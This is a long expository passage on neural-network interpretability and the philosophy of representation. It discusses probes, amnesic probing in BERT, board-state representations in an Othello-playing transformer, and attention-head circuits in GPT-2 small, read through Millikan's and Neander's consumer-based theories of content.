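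A probe then classified new sentences as past or present tense from a network's vectors. In one design, its accuracy was 82.8% for the network trained only on past-tense sentences and 82.9% for the network trained on both tenses, compared with 50% for guessing. Tense was about as easy to decode from the first network, where it had no use, as from the second.

Much of this information came from the word vectors, which another system had learned from a large body of text. When the networks started from random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell to 63.1% after past-only training and 63.8% after mixed training. Both accuracies were still above chance and still nearly equal.

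In a cleaner test, Ravichander and colleagues had a network compare strings of the letters a and b, where one string counted as following from another if both began with the same letter. They inserted the letter c at random into half the strings. The c was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could still detect it in the network's vectors well above chance. Networks with shorter vectors did the task equally well but kept less information about the c, so this information may survive partly because longer vectors have room for it.

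Baker and colleagues give the example of a rat looking for food in a maze. Its brain might hold easily decoded details of the walls' texture, although they don't help it find the food. These experiments show that networks can carry such details too. They don't show how much of what a large language model carries is of this kind, because almost any fact about a sentence will help to predict the next word somewhere in the model's training text.

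### Removing a property from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed a property from the vectors of BERT, a language model, and checked whether the model's predictions got worse. BERT has twelve layers and vectors of 768 numbers, and Google had already trained it, mainly to fill in hidden words.

Their method begins with a linear probe for the property, such as a word's part of speech. The probe's weights pick out directions in the space of activations, and for each direction w (of length one) the researchers subtract from every vector x whatever lies along it:

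x ← x − (w · x) w

That probe can no longer find the property in the vectors, but another linear probe might find it along other directions, so they train a new one on what is left and subtract again. They stop when a new probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common label. Since any damage to a vector may harm predictions, they also remove the same number of random directions as a control.

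In the main experiment they edited the vectors that leave the last layer, so only the output layer read the edited vectors. The input included the words BERT had to predict, and without editing it got 94% of them right.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
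| Part of speech (45 kinds) | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (12 kinds) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe can find where phrases start with 85% accuracy and where they end with 83%, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common label. Removing this information did not harm the model's predictions, but removing part-of-speech information clearly did. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret, because the test removed 738 of 768 directions, and removing any 738 ruins the predictions.

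BERT's errors also fit what the researchers had removed. With part of speech gone and the words hidden, it put "rotate" in place of "and", and "say" in place of "of". Its accuracy fell from 78.0% to 4.3% on conjunctions, but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. This is roughly the pattern Cao asks for, in which altering a representation changes behaviour in a way that matches its supposed content.

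BERT's layers above the middle of the network make some use of phrase boundaries, even if the output layer makes little or none. Elazar and colleagues removed phrase boundaries from earlier layers and let the rest of the network run, with the words hidden. The losses were modest, and they were largest when the boundaries were removed from the middle layers, with layers five and seven mattering most for the start of a phrase and layer six for the end.

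Whether the words are hidden or visible also matters, because BERT's components got their functions from training, which mostly hid the words to be predicted. With hidden words, removing information about phrase ends from the last layer lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. The effect is small, but it suggests that the output layer is at least slightly sensitive to phrase boundaries in this setting.

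### A network that predicts Othello moves

Propositions are hard to look for in language, because nobody has a complete list of what a sentence makes true. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) uses the board game Othello instead. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour.

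The researchers trained a transformer with eight layers on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each token was the name of a square, so the network was given lists of moves but no board, colours or rules. The move it ranked most likely was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. The researchers also picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another network without any games that started with it. That network's error rate was 0.02%, so it can't simply have memorized games.

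To test whether the network kept track of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer. Probes with a hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer, compared with about 25% on an untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board in a nonlinear form.

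Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, labelled discs as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white. A linear probe then classified 99.6% of squares correctly at the best layer.

The two results fit together, and the example of two bits and their product explains why. For an occupied square, let s be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc's colour, with black as +1 and white as −1, is then:

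colour = s · t

On Black's turn, "mine" means black, and on White's turn it means white. If the network's vector holds s and t along separate directions, a linear probe can read s, but multiplying s by t takes a probe with a hidden layer. The non-linear probes probably succeeded by doing this multiplication themselves, a much smaller version of what the eight-layer alignment maps did in Sutter and colleagues' experiments.

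The accuracy of the linear probes supports this explanation. About 53% of the squares in the data were empty, and whether a square is empty is easy to work out from a list of moves, because a square stays occupied once someone has played there. A probe that identified every empty square and chose black or white at random for the rest would be right 53 + 23.5 = 76.5% of the time. In the two papers, linear probes for black and white were at most 75% and 80% accurate.

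### Why the network's description suits its reader

In Othello, the later layers have to find legal moves, and the rule for these is the same on every turn only if it is stated in terms of "mine" and "yours". A move to an empty square is legal if a line of the opponent's discs runs from it and ends in one of the player's own. The labels "black" and "white" seem natural because anyone watching the game sees discs of those colors, but they require a separate rule for each player.

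This affects what a single hidden unit in a feed-forward block can detect. For example, the squares C0, D1 and E2 lie in a diagonal row, and the player can legally move to C0 if it is empty, D1 is "yours" and E2 is "mine". A unit that gives each of these three conditions a weight of 1, and fires if the total is greater than 2, detects the pattern perfectly.

Now suppose that the vector held colours instead. With C0 empty, let d and e be the colours of the discs on D1 and E2, again with +1 for black and −1 for white. The unit computes a score and fires if it is positive:

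score = u·d + v·e + w·t + c

On Black's turn the unit should fire for d = −1, e = +1, t = +1. On White's turn it should fire for d = +1, e = −1, t = −1. All the signs are opposite, so the two scores add up to 2c, and c must be positive. The unit must not fire for the same discs on the wrong player's turn, that is, for d = −1, e = +1, t = −1 or for d = +1, e = −1, t = +1. These two are also opposites, and their scores also add up to 2c, so c can't be positive, and no choice of weights handles all four cases.

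A feed-forward block could still find the legal moves from colours by dividing the work between two units, one for each player, though it would need about twice as many units. By the working definition, then, a whole block might be able to read both formats in a single stage, but a single unit can read only "mine" and "yours".

There is good evidence that later layers have units like this. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tried to predict each hidden unit's activation from the state of the board using decision trees, which are short sequences of yes-or-no questions, such as whether C0 is empty, then whether D1 is "yours", then whether E2 is "mine". Simple trees explained most of the variation in 913 of the 2,048 units in layer 5 (counting layers from 0 to 7). Units that detect legal moves were concentrated in layers 5 and 6, whereas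 layers 0 to 4 seemed mainly to work out the board. The trees did about as well with the board that linear probes decoded from the network's own vectors as with the true board.

Nanda and colleagues compare the choice of labels to the case of a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron seems to represent distance non-linearly, but Newton's law of gravitation uses squared distance, so perhaps the neuron represents that directly. They conclude that what counts as a natural feature may depend on the observer. On a consumer theory, it depends on the network's later components. Squared distance suits a component that calculates gravitational force, while plain distance would be better for one that estimates how long a walk will take.

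The content of a representation is also clearer in Othello than in language. With the answer sheets, training couldn't separate the truth from the author's opinion. In the random games, a program that always followed the rules generated the moves, so a prediction's success depended on the actual state of the board. The content is less clear for the network that Li and colleagues trained on championship games. They found that many squares irrelevant to a move's legality influenced the network's predictions, as we would expect if its job was to predict what experts play.

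### Editing the board

A probe can't establish that later layers use the board, so Li and colleagues edited the board inside the network. They chose a game and a square and adjusted the network's vector until the non-linear probe reported a different state for that square. They repeated the adjustment at each later layer, then let the network predict the next move. If the edited board had N legal moves, they took the network's top N moves and counted the legal ones that were missing and the illegal ones that appeared.

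Nanda and colleagues found that a simpler edit works as well. Their probe has one direction for "mine", one for "yours" and one for "empty" at each square, and they just added the right direction to the vector at every layer. They also tried deleting a disc. The average number of errors per board was:

| Edit | No edit | Adjusted with the non-linear probe | Added a linear direction |
|---|---|---|---|
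| Change a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Delete a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

In Li and colleagues' experiment, edits worked even for boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce, reducing errors from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have learned what to do with those boards by associating them with games it had seen. The later layers seem to apply something like the rules to whatever board the vector encodes, even a false board.

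The edits are strong evidence that the later layers act on the state of individual squares, but they don't prove that the network always works out its moves from the board. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer where the probes first got the whole board right with the layer where the network's predictions first became correct. From about the middle of the game onwards, the predictions were sometimes correct at an earlier layer, and this happened more often towards the end. Perhaps a shortcut is good enough when only a few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves. Yet editing the board late in the game still changed the predictions, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network may combine several ways of finding legal moves.

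The edits also don't show that the probe has found the one direction the later layers use. *MetaOthello* (2026) studies networks that learned more than one variant of Othello. In these networks, the direction a probe finds for a square in the ordinary game is only moderately similar to the one for a variant called DelFlank. But adding the ordinary game's directions changed the predictions on DelFlank boards about as accurately as adding DelFlank's own. Two directions that look different to a researcher may therefore have the same effect on the components that read them.

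Similar methods have worked on text. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) used stories in which facts change without anyone stating the change. If a player takes the only key out of a chest, the chest becomes empty. Linear probes were trained on two language models, BART and T5, to classify propositions such as "the chest is empty" as true, false or unknown. In text-based adventure games, the probes got every proposition right for 95% and 97% of the objects and pairs of objects. A baseline without a language model reached 82%, so many of the propositions were easy to guess. Editing the vectors changed the models' later text in predictable ways. A language model's later layers can evidently use such propositions, though the results are less tidy than for Othello.

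### Waking a dormant pathway

An edit can change a network's output even if the network never uses the edited information. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how, and a simplified version of the argument involves only two directions.

Suppose that p and q are perpendicular directions of length one. A vector's coordinate along p is +1 when the sentence so far is true and −1 when it is false, but no later component reads p. Some later component does read q, and a negative coordinate there would make the network output "False". But on every ordinary input the coordinate along q is 0, so this pathway is dormant. A researcher who looks for a single direction that tracks truth could settle on the one halfway between them:

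v = (p + q) / √2

The coordinate along v is 1/√2 for a true sentence and −1/√2 for a false one, so v separates the two perfectly. The researcher now takes the vector for a true sentence and gives it the v-coordinate of a false one, which means moving it by −√2 along v:

−√2 · v = −(p + q)

The coordinate along p falls from 1 to 0, which has no effect. The coordinate along q falls from 0 to −1, which makes the network output "False". The edit created a signal that the later layers never receive in normal operation, though the result makes it look as if they had been using the truth of the sentence all along.

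In this example, we can detect the problem by editing each direction separately. Replacing the coordinate along p does nothing because nothing reads it, and replacing the coordinate along q does nothing because it is 0 for both sentences. Only editing the mixture of the two has an effect. In a real network, though, researchers don't know in advance how to split a direction into these parts. Makelov and colleagues found such cases in language models, including GPT-2 small.

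A dormant pathway probably doesn't explain the Othello results. Adding a direction at every layer could well produce vectors that the network never computes by itself, but a dormant pathway would have to respond correctly to changes in each of the squares, on boards that can't occur in a game. Singh and colleagues' decision trees also describe how hidden units respond to the board during ordinary games, without any editing, so this pathway is already active.

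### Repairing a deletion

The opposite mistake is also possible, because a network can use a piece of information and still do well after researchers delete it. Imagine that one attention head adds 3 to the score of the correct word, and that a backup head adds 2 only when the first is missing. If we delete the first head, the score falls by 1 instead of 3. Researchers call this *self-repair*. How much a network compensates varies from one input to the next, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026).

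Editing a single layer of the Othello network is often not enough. In one case, Li and colleagues changed the colour of a disc at the fifth layer, but the probe found the original colour again at the next layer. When they made the same change at several layers in a row, it lasted. The original colour may have returned partly because they edited only the vector at the latest move, so attention heads in the next layer could still draw on the vectors at earlier moves. Nanda and colleagues also had to edit several layers. They suggest that later layers either use information that earlier layers had already added to the stream or actively reverse the edit.

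Elazar and colleagues found something similar in BERT. With the words visible, they removed part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers and trained new probes on the layers above. These probes came within 6 to 13 percentage points of the usual accuracy. The method removes only what a linear probe can find, so a later feed-forward block may have recovered the information from nonlinear traces.

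So if researchers delete a fact at one layer and the predictions don't change, the network may have got it from somewhere else. But Elazar and colleagues removed phrase boundaries from BERT's last layer, where only the output layer follows and no further components could restore them. If a deletion there doesn't change the predictions, that is better evidence that the output layer doesn't need the information.

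### Causal relevance and causal role

Hu and colleagues distinguish a component's *causal relevance*, meaning that changing it affects the behaviour of interest, from its *causal role*, meaning what it does to produce that behaviour. In their example from zebra finches, suddenly silencing a certain brain region impairs singing at once, but singing recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing probably disturbs other regions downstream, so it doesn't prove that the region itself generates the song.

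To identify a component's role, researchers have to say what operation it performs and predict what should change, and what should stay the same, when they interfere with it. Singh and colleagues did this by deleting units in the Othello network. For each square, they chose two patterns of discs that each make a move there legal, along different lines. They then set to zero the hidden units that, according to the decision trees, respond to the first pattern. If these units detect that pattern, the network should lose confidence in the move when the first pattern makes it legal, but much less when the second does.

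For the 48 squares outside the middle of the board, deleting the units cut the move's probability to below a tenth of its original value in about 34% of the positions with the first pattern, but in only about 8% of those with the second. We wouldn't expect such a specific effect if the deletion just damaged the network in general. But in about two thirds of positions with the first pattern, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, which Singh and colleagues take to mean that the network also has other ways of predicting these moves.

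The content condition in the working definition depends on causal role. Showing that a reader's output changes when we alter a state doesn't establish what the state has to represent correctly for the reader to perform its function. The evidence from the Othello units comes closer to establishing this, because their function is to raise the probability of a legal move, and they succeed only if the squares in their pattern hold the discs that the pattern specifies.

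### What triggers a feature, and what it does

Language model researchers often divide activations into *features*, directions that they hope correspond to single concepts. To label a feature, they usually collect the passages that activate it most strongly and have another language model summarize what they have in common, so the label describes the inputs that activate the feature. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues argued in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) that such labels often fail to capture how the feature affects the model's output.

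They proposed describing a feature by its effects instead. One method artificially strengthens the feature and finds the tokens whose scores rise most. Another multiplies the feature's direction by the output layer's matrix and picks the tokens with the highest scores. These descriptions predicted the effects of features better than the usual ones did, and combining the two kinds worked best. The output-based descriptions also helped find text that activated features researchers had thought were never active.

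This resembles the dispute over the frog. Researchers who label a component by summarizing the passages that activate it focus on the producer, as Neander did, whereas Gur-Arieh and colleagues examine what happens downstream, as Millikan did.

The two aren't quite the same, however. Describing the frog's signal by its output would give "makes the tongue shoot out", but Millikan thinks the signal means that there is food here. To get from the output to the meaning, we need to know what had to be true for the response to succeed. Similarly, if strengthening a feature raises the score of "Paris", we know what the feature does but not when that would be the right thing to do. The feature may represent that the passage is about France, that the next word is the name of a city, or something else. The passages that activate the feature help us decide between these, which may be one reason why combining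 both kinds of description works best.

In *MetaOthello*, the effects of the swapped probes establish that the later layers treat two directions alike. But we can say what both directions represent only because we know the rules of the game.

### One consumer or many?

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg 2025) divides a network into an earlier part, which turns the input into a state, and a later part, which turns the state into an output. The state contains a model of the world if a simple function, such as a linear one, maps it to a simplified description of the world. The network can be divided at any layer, so which layers count as the reader depends on where the division is made. If the Othello network is divided after the third layer, the later part includes components that still compute the board state, whereas after the fifth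 layer most of the remaining computation finds legal moves.

There is still a case for treating the later layers as a single consumer, since training measured success only by the network's final prediction. A fact that makes no difference to any later layer can't have helped the network succeed, so all the later layers together are the right reader to consider when asking whether a state has ever helped.

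But the later layers together are too large a reader to show that a fact is explicit. They process the vector in many stages, so a fact they can use may be no more explicit in it than the cup is in the pattern of light on the eye.

Later components also differ in how they respond to the same information. Phrase boundaries affect the middle layers of BERT but have little effect on its output layer. When researchers edit the Othello network's representation of a square, the units that detect legal moves respond to the edited board, while other components in the same layers may be restoring the original one.

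Hu and colleagues describe a comparable case that neuroscientists have studied in mice. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, neural activity in both halves of its anterior lateral motor cortex predicts that movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity soon returned to normal, but activity didn't recover when they silenced both. The halves were therefore partly independent, and each could restore the other. Deleting one reader at a time and then several at once could similarly show how much a network's later layers depend on one another.

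In the Othello network, some of these smaller readers are fairly well understood. The fact that a certain disc belongs to the opponent is explicit for a unit in layer 5 that combines it with information about two other squares in a single step. The same fact may have no effect on the unit next to it, which detects legal moves on the other side of the board.

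## Can a state be explicit for one attention head and not for another?

A hidden unit in one of GPT-2 small's feed-forward blocks has a weight for each of the 768 numbers in the running vector, so any of them can affect it. An attention head compresses the vector to 64 numbers. Information lost in this step can't affect the head, even if a probe could easily find it in the full vector. All twelve heads in a layer receive the same vectors, but each may lose different information.

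### How a head reads

A head's query, key and value at position i come from the running vector x(i) and three matrices, each with 64 rows and 768 columns:

q(i) = W_Q · x(i)

k(i) = W_K · x(i)

v(i) = W_V · x(i)

When the head updates position i, the weight that it gives to position j is:

a(i, j) = exp(q(i) · k(j) / 8) / Σₘ exp(q(i) · k(m) / 8)

Here m runs over every position up to i, and 8 is the square root of 64. The head then adds the following to the stream at position i:

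output(i) = W_O · Σⱼ a(i, j) · v(j)

These formulas leave out some constants.

Each row of W_Q takes the dot product of the vector with one direction, so the query depends on at most 64 of the vector's 768 dimensions. At least 704 dimensions remain that have no effect on it. If n is any vector that lies entirely within them, then:

W_Q · (x + n) = W_Q · x + W_Q · n = W_Q · x

The same is true of keys and values. Even if the three matrices depend on different dimensions, together they cover at most 192, so at least 576 of the 768 have no effect on the head. The twelve query matrices in a layer have 12 × 64 = 768 rows in total, so a whole layer could respond to every dimension even though each head responds to at most 192 of them.

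*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and every layer communicates through it. The stream has many more dimensions than a head uses, so two heads can write to separate *subspaces* (sets of directions) and never interact.

A head also can't use anything computed in later layers, so a head in the fourth layer has no access to what the sixth layer computes about an earlier word. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a head may therefore have to compute something that the network also computes elsewhere, but too late for that head to use.

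### Two heads and three numbers

A vector of three numbers is enough to show how a state could be explicit for one attention head and not for another. Suppose head A reads along the direction (1, 0, 0), so it gets the first number, and head B reads along (0, 1, 1), so it gets the sum of the other two. A probe reads only the second number.

| State | Change from the first state | Head A | Head B | Probe |
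|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1, 3) | none | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| (2, 0, 2) | add (0, 1, −1) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| (3, −1, 3) | add (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| (2, 0, 3) | add (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Adding (0, 1, −1) changes neither head's reading, because the changes to B's two numbers cancel. The probe can still tell the two states apart. Adding (1, 0, 0) affects only A, and adding (0, 1, 0) affects only B.

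Suppose that the first number is high when the sentence so far is a question. A can respond to this in a single stage. B's reading doesn't depend on the first number, so B can't recover it afterwards. But if questions in the network's usual text also tended to have a higher sum of the other two numbers, B could detect questions that way. So checking that a head ignores one direction that tracks a fact doesn't show that the fact is unavailable to the head. Researchers could instead train a probe on the head's own queries, keys and values, since anything missing from all of these is missing from the head's output.

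In GPT-2 small, the separation is a little less clean than in the example. The model rescales every vector to a standard size before a head reads it, so a large change in dimensions the head does not read can scale all its readings by the same factor.

### Completing a sentence with the right name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced in detail how attention heads in GPT-2 small respond to one another in one task, completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right word is "Mary", the name that hasn't been repeated. Over more than 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the right name above the other name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference in score was 3.56.

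Wang and colleagues needed to find out which heads affect which others. Editing a vector in the usual way changes the input to every later component, so they developed *path patching*, which replaces what one head sends along direct routes to chosen receivers and leaves the other heads' outputs unchanged. The replacement comes from a sentence with the same grammar but three unrelated names. If the model's preference for "Mary" shrinks, those receivers depended on that head's signal. Testing whether a state is explicit for a particular reader requires this kind of intervention on a single reader.

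Researchers refer to heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so 9.9 is the tenth head in the tenth layer. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that do most of the work. The main ones are:

| Heads | Position they update | Position they attend to | What they contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads (2.2, 4.11) | "went" | first "John" | "went" comes after "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads (0.1, 3.0) | second "John" | first "John" | where the earlier "John" is |
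| Induction heads (5.5, 6.9) | second "John" | "went" | where the earlier "John" is |
| Inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10) | final "to" | second "John" | which name to avoid |
| Name-mover heads (9.6, 9.9, 10.0) | final "to" | "Mary" | a higher score for "Mary" |

Together, these heads use all three of a head's inputs. The previous-token heads alter the key at "went", which lets the induction heads find that position, as in the earlier "Mrs Abbot" example. The duplicate-token and induction heads write a signal at the second "John", and the inhibition heads copy it to the end of the sentence through their values. There it changes the queries of the name-mover heads, which attend less to "John" and therefore copy "Mary". For this signal, then, the inhibition heads act mainly as relays, and the name-mover heads are the most likely consumers.

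To find out what the inhibition heads write, Wang and colleagues replaced their output with output from altered sentences. The signal turned out to have two parts. One identifies the repeated name ("avoid John"), and the other identifies its place ("avoid the name that stands there"), whatever name that is. The average gap between the scores of the right and wrong names was:

| Name part of the signal | Place part unchanged | Place part reversed |
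|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| From random names | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple formula fits these six numbers with a mean error of 7% of the normal gap:

gap ≈ 2.31 · P + 0.99 · N

P is +1 if the place part is the original and −1 if it is reversed. N is defined the same way for the name part, except that it is 0 for random names. The place matters more than twice as much as the name.

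When Wang and colleagues kept these 26 heads and fixed the other attention heads at their average output, the model kept 87% of the original gap. But when they searched for groups of heads whose removal affected the 26-head circuit and the full model differently, they found differences of up to 3.09 points, so the account is incomplete. Disabling the three name-mover heads reduced the gap by only 5%, because backup heads took over. Their account also omits the feed-forward blocks, although the model couldn't do the task when they disabled all of those after the first layer. They also don't fully understand why the inhibition heads attend to the second "John".

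### Narrow channels between heads

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, asked how much of the stream such a signal occupies. They split each head's matrices into simple pieces with a standard technique, singular value decomposition. For the comparison of queries with keys, this gives:

q(i) · k(j) = Σₙ σₙ · (uₙ · x(i)) · (wₙ · x(j))

There are at most 64 pieces. Piece n reads one direction, uₙ, at the position the head is updating, and another, wₙ, at the position the head might attend to. It multiplies the two readings by each other and by its strength, σₙ.

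A single piece can switch a head's attention from one name to another. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a piece has a strength of 3 after scaling, and that its reading is −1 at the first name and +1 at the second. If its reading at the final word is +1, the two names get scores of −3 and +3, and the second name gets 99.8% of the attention the two receive. If the reading at the final word is −1, the first name gets 99.8%. The head responds to whether the readings at the final word and at a name have the same sign, which a linear probe can't detect even with access to both vectors.

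Merullo and colleagues measured how well the output of an earlier head matches what a later head reads. For two single pieces of the heads' weight matrices, their score is the absolute cosine of the angle between the direction that one writes and the direction that the other reads. A score of 0 means that the later piece doesn't respond to the earlier one. With whole matrices the results were mostly noise, but with single pieces the pairs of heads already known to interact stood out. One piece of head 8.6 matched the queries of head 9.9 better than the other 63 did, by about five standard deviations. Removing one such piece from an inhibition head usually reduced the difference between 9.9's attention to the right and wrong names by 7 to 14%, though removing it from head 7.3 had little effect.

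They then replaced the whole output of head 8.10 with a point on the line along which its best-matching piece writes. When the point was towards one end of the line, head 9.9 avoided whichever name came first, and when it was towards the other end, head 9.9 avoided the second, regardless of what the names were. The researchers took the line from the weights and chose the point themselves, so the replacement carried no information from the sentence about which name to avoid.

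Makelov and colleagues' warning about dormant pathways applies here, and Merullo and colleagues checked for such pathways by exchanging values in these channels between pairs of similar sentences. The exchange removed 97.5% of the gap between the two names' scores on average, but the model switched to the other name in only 35% of cases. The channels evidently account for much of the model's preference between the names, but not all of it. Merullo and colleagues also found a two-dimensional channel from a duplicate-token head to the inhibition heads, but no equally narrow channel for signals that alter keys.

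The model uses the same channel for other tasks. Merullo and colleagues gave it a list of objects, repeated all but one in a different order, and had it name the missing one. By setting the outputs of three inhibition heads, they could direct head 9.9 to any object in a short list. Nearby settings directed it to neighbouring objects, much as similar bee dances indicate nearby places. This orderly correspondence between settings and objects broke down at around nine or ten objects. With suitable settings, accuracy for lists of three objects rose from 64% to 86%. Head 9.9 could therefore respond to more precise signals than the earlier layers normally supplied.

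### Which signals make a head attend?

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, report that most earlier heads write something into the subspaces a given head reads, even though a head can ignore 704 dimensions. Listing those earlier heads therefore isn't enough to find the head's signals, and we need to know which contributions make a difference. Franco and Crovella split each score in GPT-2 small into the pieces described above and set aside the largest group that added up to zero or less. Usually 20 or fewer pieces remained, often just two or three, and which ones remained depended on the sentence.

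Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, replaced this rule of thumb with a causal one. Each time a head attends to a position, they look for the smallest set of earlier components and the smallest subspace such that the head wouldn't have attended there if those components hadn't written to that subspace.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, refined the method by treating each combination of one earlier component and one direction as a separate candidate signal. A head in the tenth layer of GPT-2 small has more than 7,000 candidates at each position it reads. The researchers remove candidates in order of their effect on the head's attention, strongest first, until the attention falls below a threshold. Most of the signals they found use a single direction. The average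 trace for a name-completion sentence had 154 signals across 85 components, compared with 639 signals across 205 components under the earlier method.

The researchers then had a language model describe 13,406 signals from GPT-2 small by looking at text where each was strong. For 63% of the signals, the description fitted such text better than random text, compared with 50% for Pythia-160M and 31% for the larger Gemma-2 2B. This is a weak test, and the judge was also a language model, but the signals were identified by their effect on a head's attention, so the researchers did not have to guess the reader first.

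Head 9.9 receives markedly different signals depending on the order of the names. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a feature that the automatic description calls "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes the same feature at the final "to", and head 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the two match. When the correct name comes first, this feature can't identify it, and the model relies on more general cues about parallel structure. The signals at the final word in the two orders point in partly opposite directions, as we would expect if head 9.9 reads a line running from "avoid the first name" to "avoid the second".

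The fit between a head and its signals probably comes from training both together. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) trained a tiny network to store 20 features in vectors of ten numbers. Without an attention head, the features formed ten pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. The researchers then added a head that had to attend whenever one particular feature was present at the first position and another at the second. A single strong piece of the head did this, and it lined up with the two features. These two features also ended up at right angles to all the others, which then no longer interfered with them. The consumer thus changed the vehicles, much as bees that follow dances help to shape how other bees dance.

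By the working definition, there is a good case that the position of the repeated name is explicit for head 9.9. The head can act on it in one stage, and it copies the right name only if the signal is correct. Nobody has followed this signal through training, so the claim that the head's *job* is to respond to it rests on how well the parts fit together. There is less direct evidence that the signal is not explicit for some other heads. A head whose matrices discard the direction carrying the signal can't read it from there, and every head must discard most directions because of its matrices' dimensions. But these studies traced heads that use the signal and didn't survey the ones that don't.

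### One vector, two uses

Two heads sometimes read different information from the same vector. This usually poses no problem for a theory of content, because the heads read different directions. In the example with three numbers, the vector contains both a vehicle for A (the first number) and a vehicle for B (the sum of the other two), and each vehicle can have its own content.

In other cases, two heads use the same information in opposite ways. Besides the name-mover heads, Wang and colleagues found two negative name-mover heads, 10.7 and 11.10, which copy names with the sign reversed and so lower the score of whatever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this makes the model less confident and so limits the loss when it is wrong. Both groups of heads depend on the vector at "Mary" to identify the same name.

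Millikan's theory handles this well. In "Biosemantics", she discusses someone who sees a chair and may want to sit on it, move it or walk around it. If their perception puts the chair in the wrong place, it hinders all these activities equally. The perception has to correspond to the room in the same way whatever the person does, so it has a single content even though it has many uses. Similarly, a vector that misidentified "Mary" would cause errors in both groups of heads.

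A harder case arises when two consumers of the same state depend on different things being true. At the second "John" in the example sentence, an induction head attends to "went", the word that followed the first "John". Such a head usually raises that word's score, which improves the prediction if the text is repeating itself. But Wang and colleagues found that the inhibition heads also use its output, as a pointer to the earlier "John". For the output layer, the natural content is "the next word is *went*", which is false because the next word is "gave". For the inhibition heads, it is something like "this name also appeared just before *went*", which is true.

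The two readers may well use different directions of that output, in which case there are again two vehicles. Wang and colleagues didn't investigate how the inhibition heads extract the pointer. But two consumers could share a direction, so the question still needs an answer.

A pluralist would accept both contents. On this view, just as a substance can be poisonous to dogs and harmless to people, a state can represent one thing for one head and something else for another. It can also be true for one and false for the other without contradiction, because truth is relative to the reader too. Pluralism follows naturally from the view that consumers determine content. Its drawback is that we can't ask whether the network has made a mistake at that point without specifying a reader.

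Both readers need "went" to have followed an earlier "John", so someone who wants a single content can choose that condition. The output layer also needs the text to repeat itself, but we could treat that as a background condition, like gravity for the bees. The state would then be true even when the text doesn't repeat, and the output layer's prediction would fail through bad luck, as the snap of Neander's frog does when the small dark thing turns out to be plastic. Millikan's chair example also supports this approach. A single consumer's needs tend to determine the content, which is how the frog's signal comes to mean food for Millikan, but a condition shared by many consumers is likely to be less specific to any one task, such as where a chair is or which word followed which. On this reasoning, a state with more kinds of consumers has a content that is *less* relative to any one of them.

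The content might also be indeterminate. In sentences with two names, "avoid the first name" and "choose the second" lead to the same behaviour, so success on such sentences isn't evidence for one content over the other. Longer lists could separate them, because avoiding the first of five objects still leaves four. Merullo and colleagues could direct head 9.9 to particular objects in a list, which suggests that the signal does more than rule out one object. Wang and colleagues, however, described the same channel in terms of avoidance. Training presumably included many kinds of text, and indeterminacy should shrink as the channel's uses become more varied, though it may never disappear.

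### Is content too cheap?

If each reader can give a state its own content, a single vector may have many contents. In GPT-2 small, 72 heads in later layers can read the vector that leaves the sixth layer, and heads may not even be the smallest readers. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella quote work by Ahmad and others in which a single head carries out several independent computations, which researchers can turn up or down separately. If every piece of every head counts as a consumer, contents become so easy to attribute that attributing them explains nothing. William Ramsey made this complaint about the word "representation".

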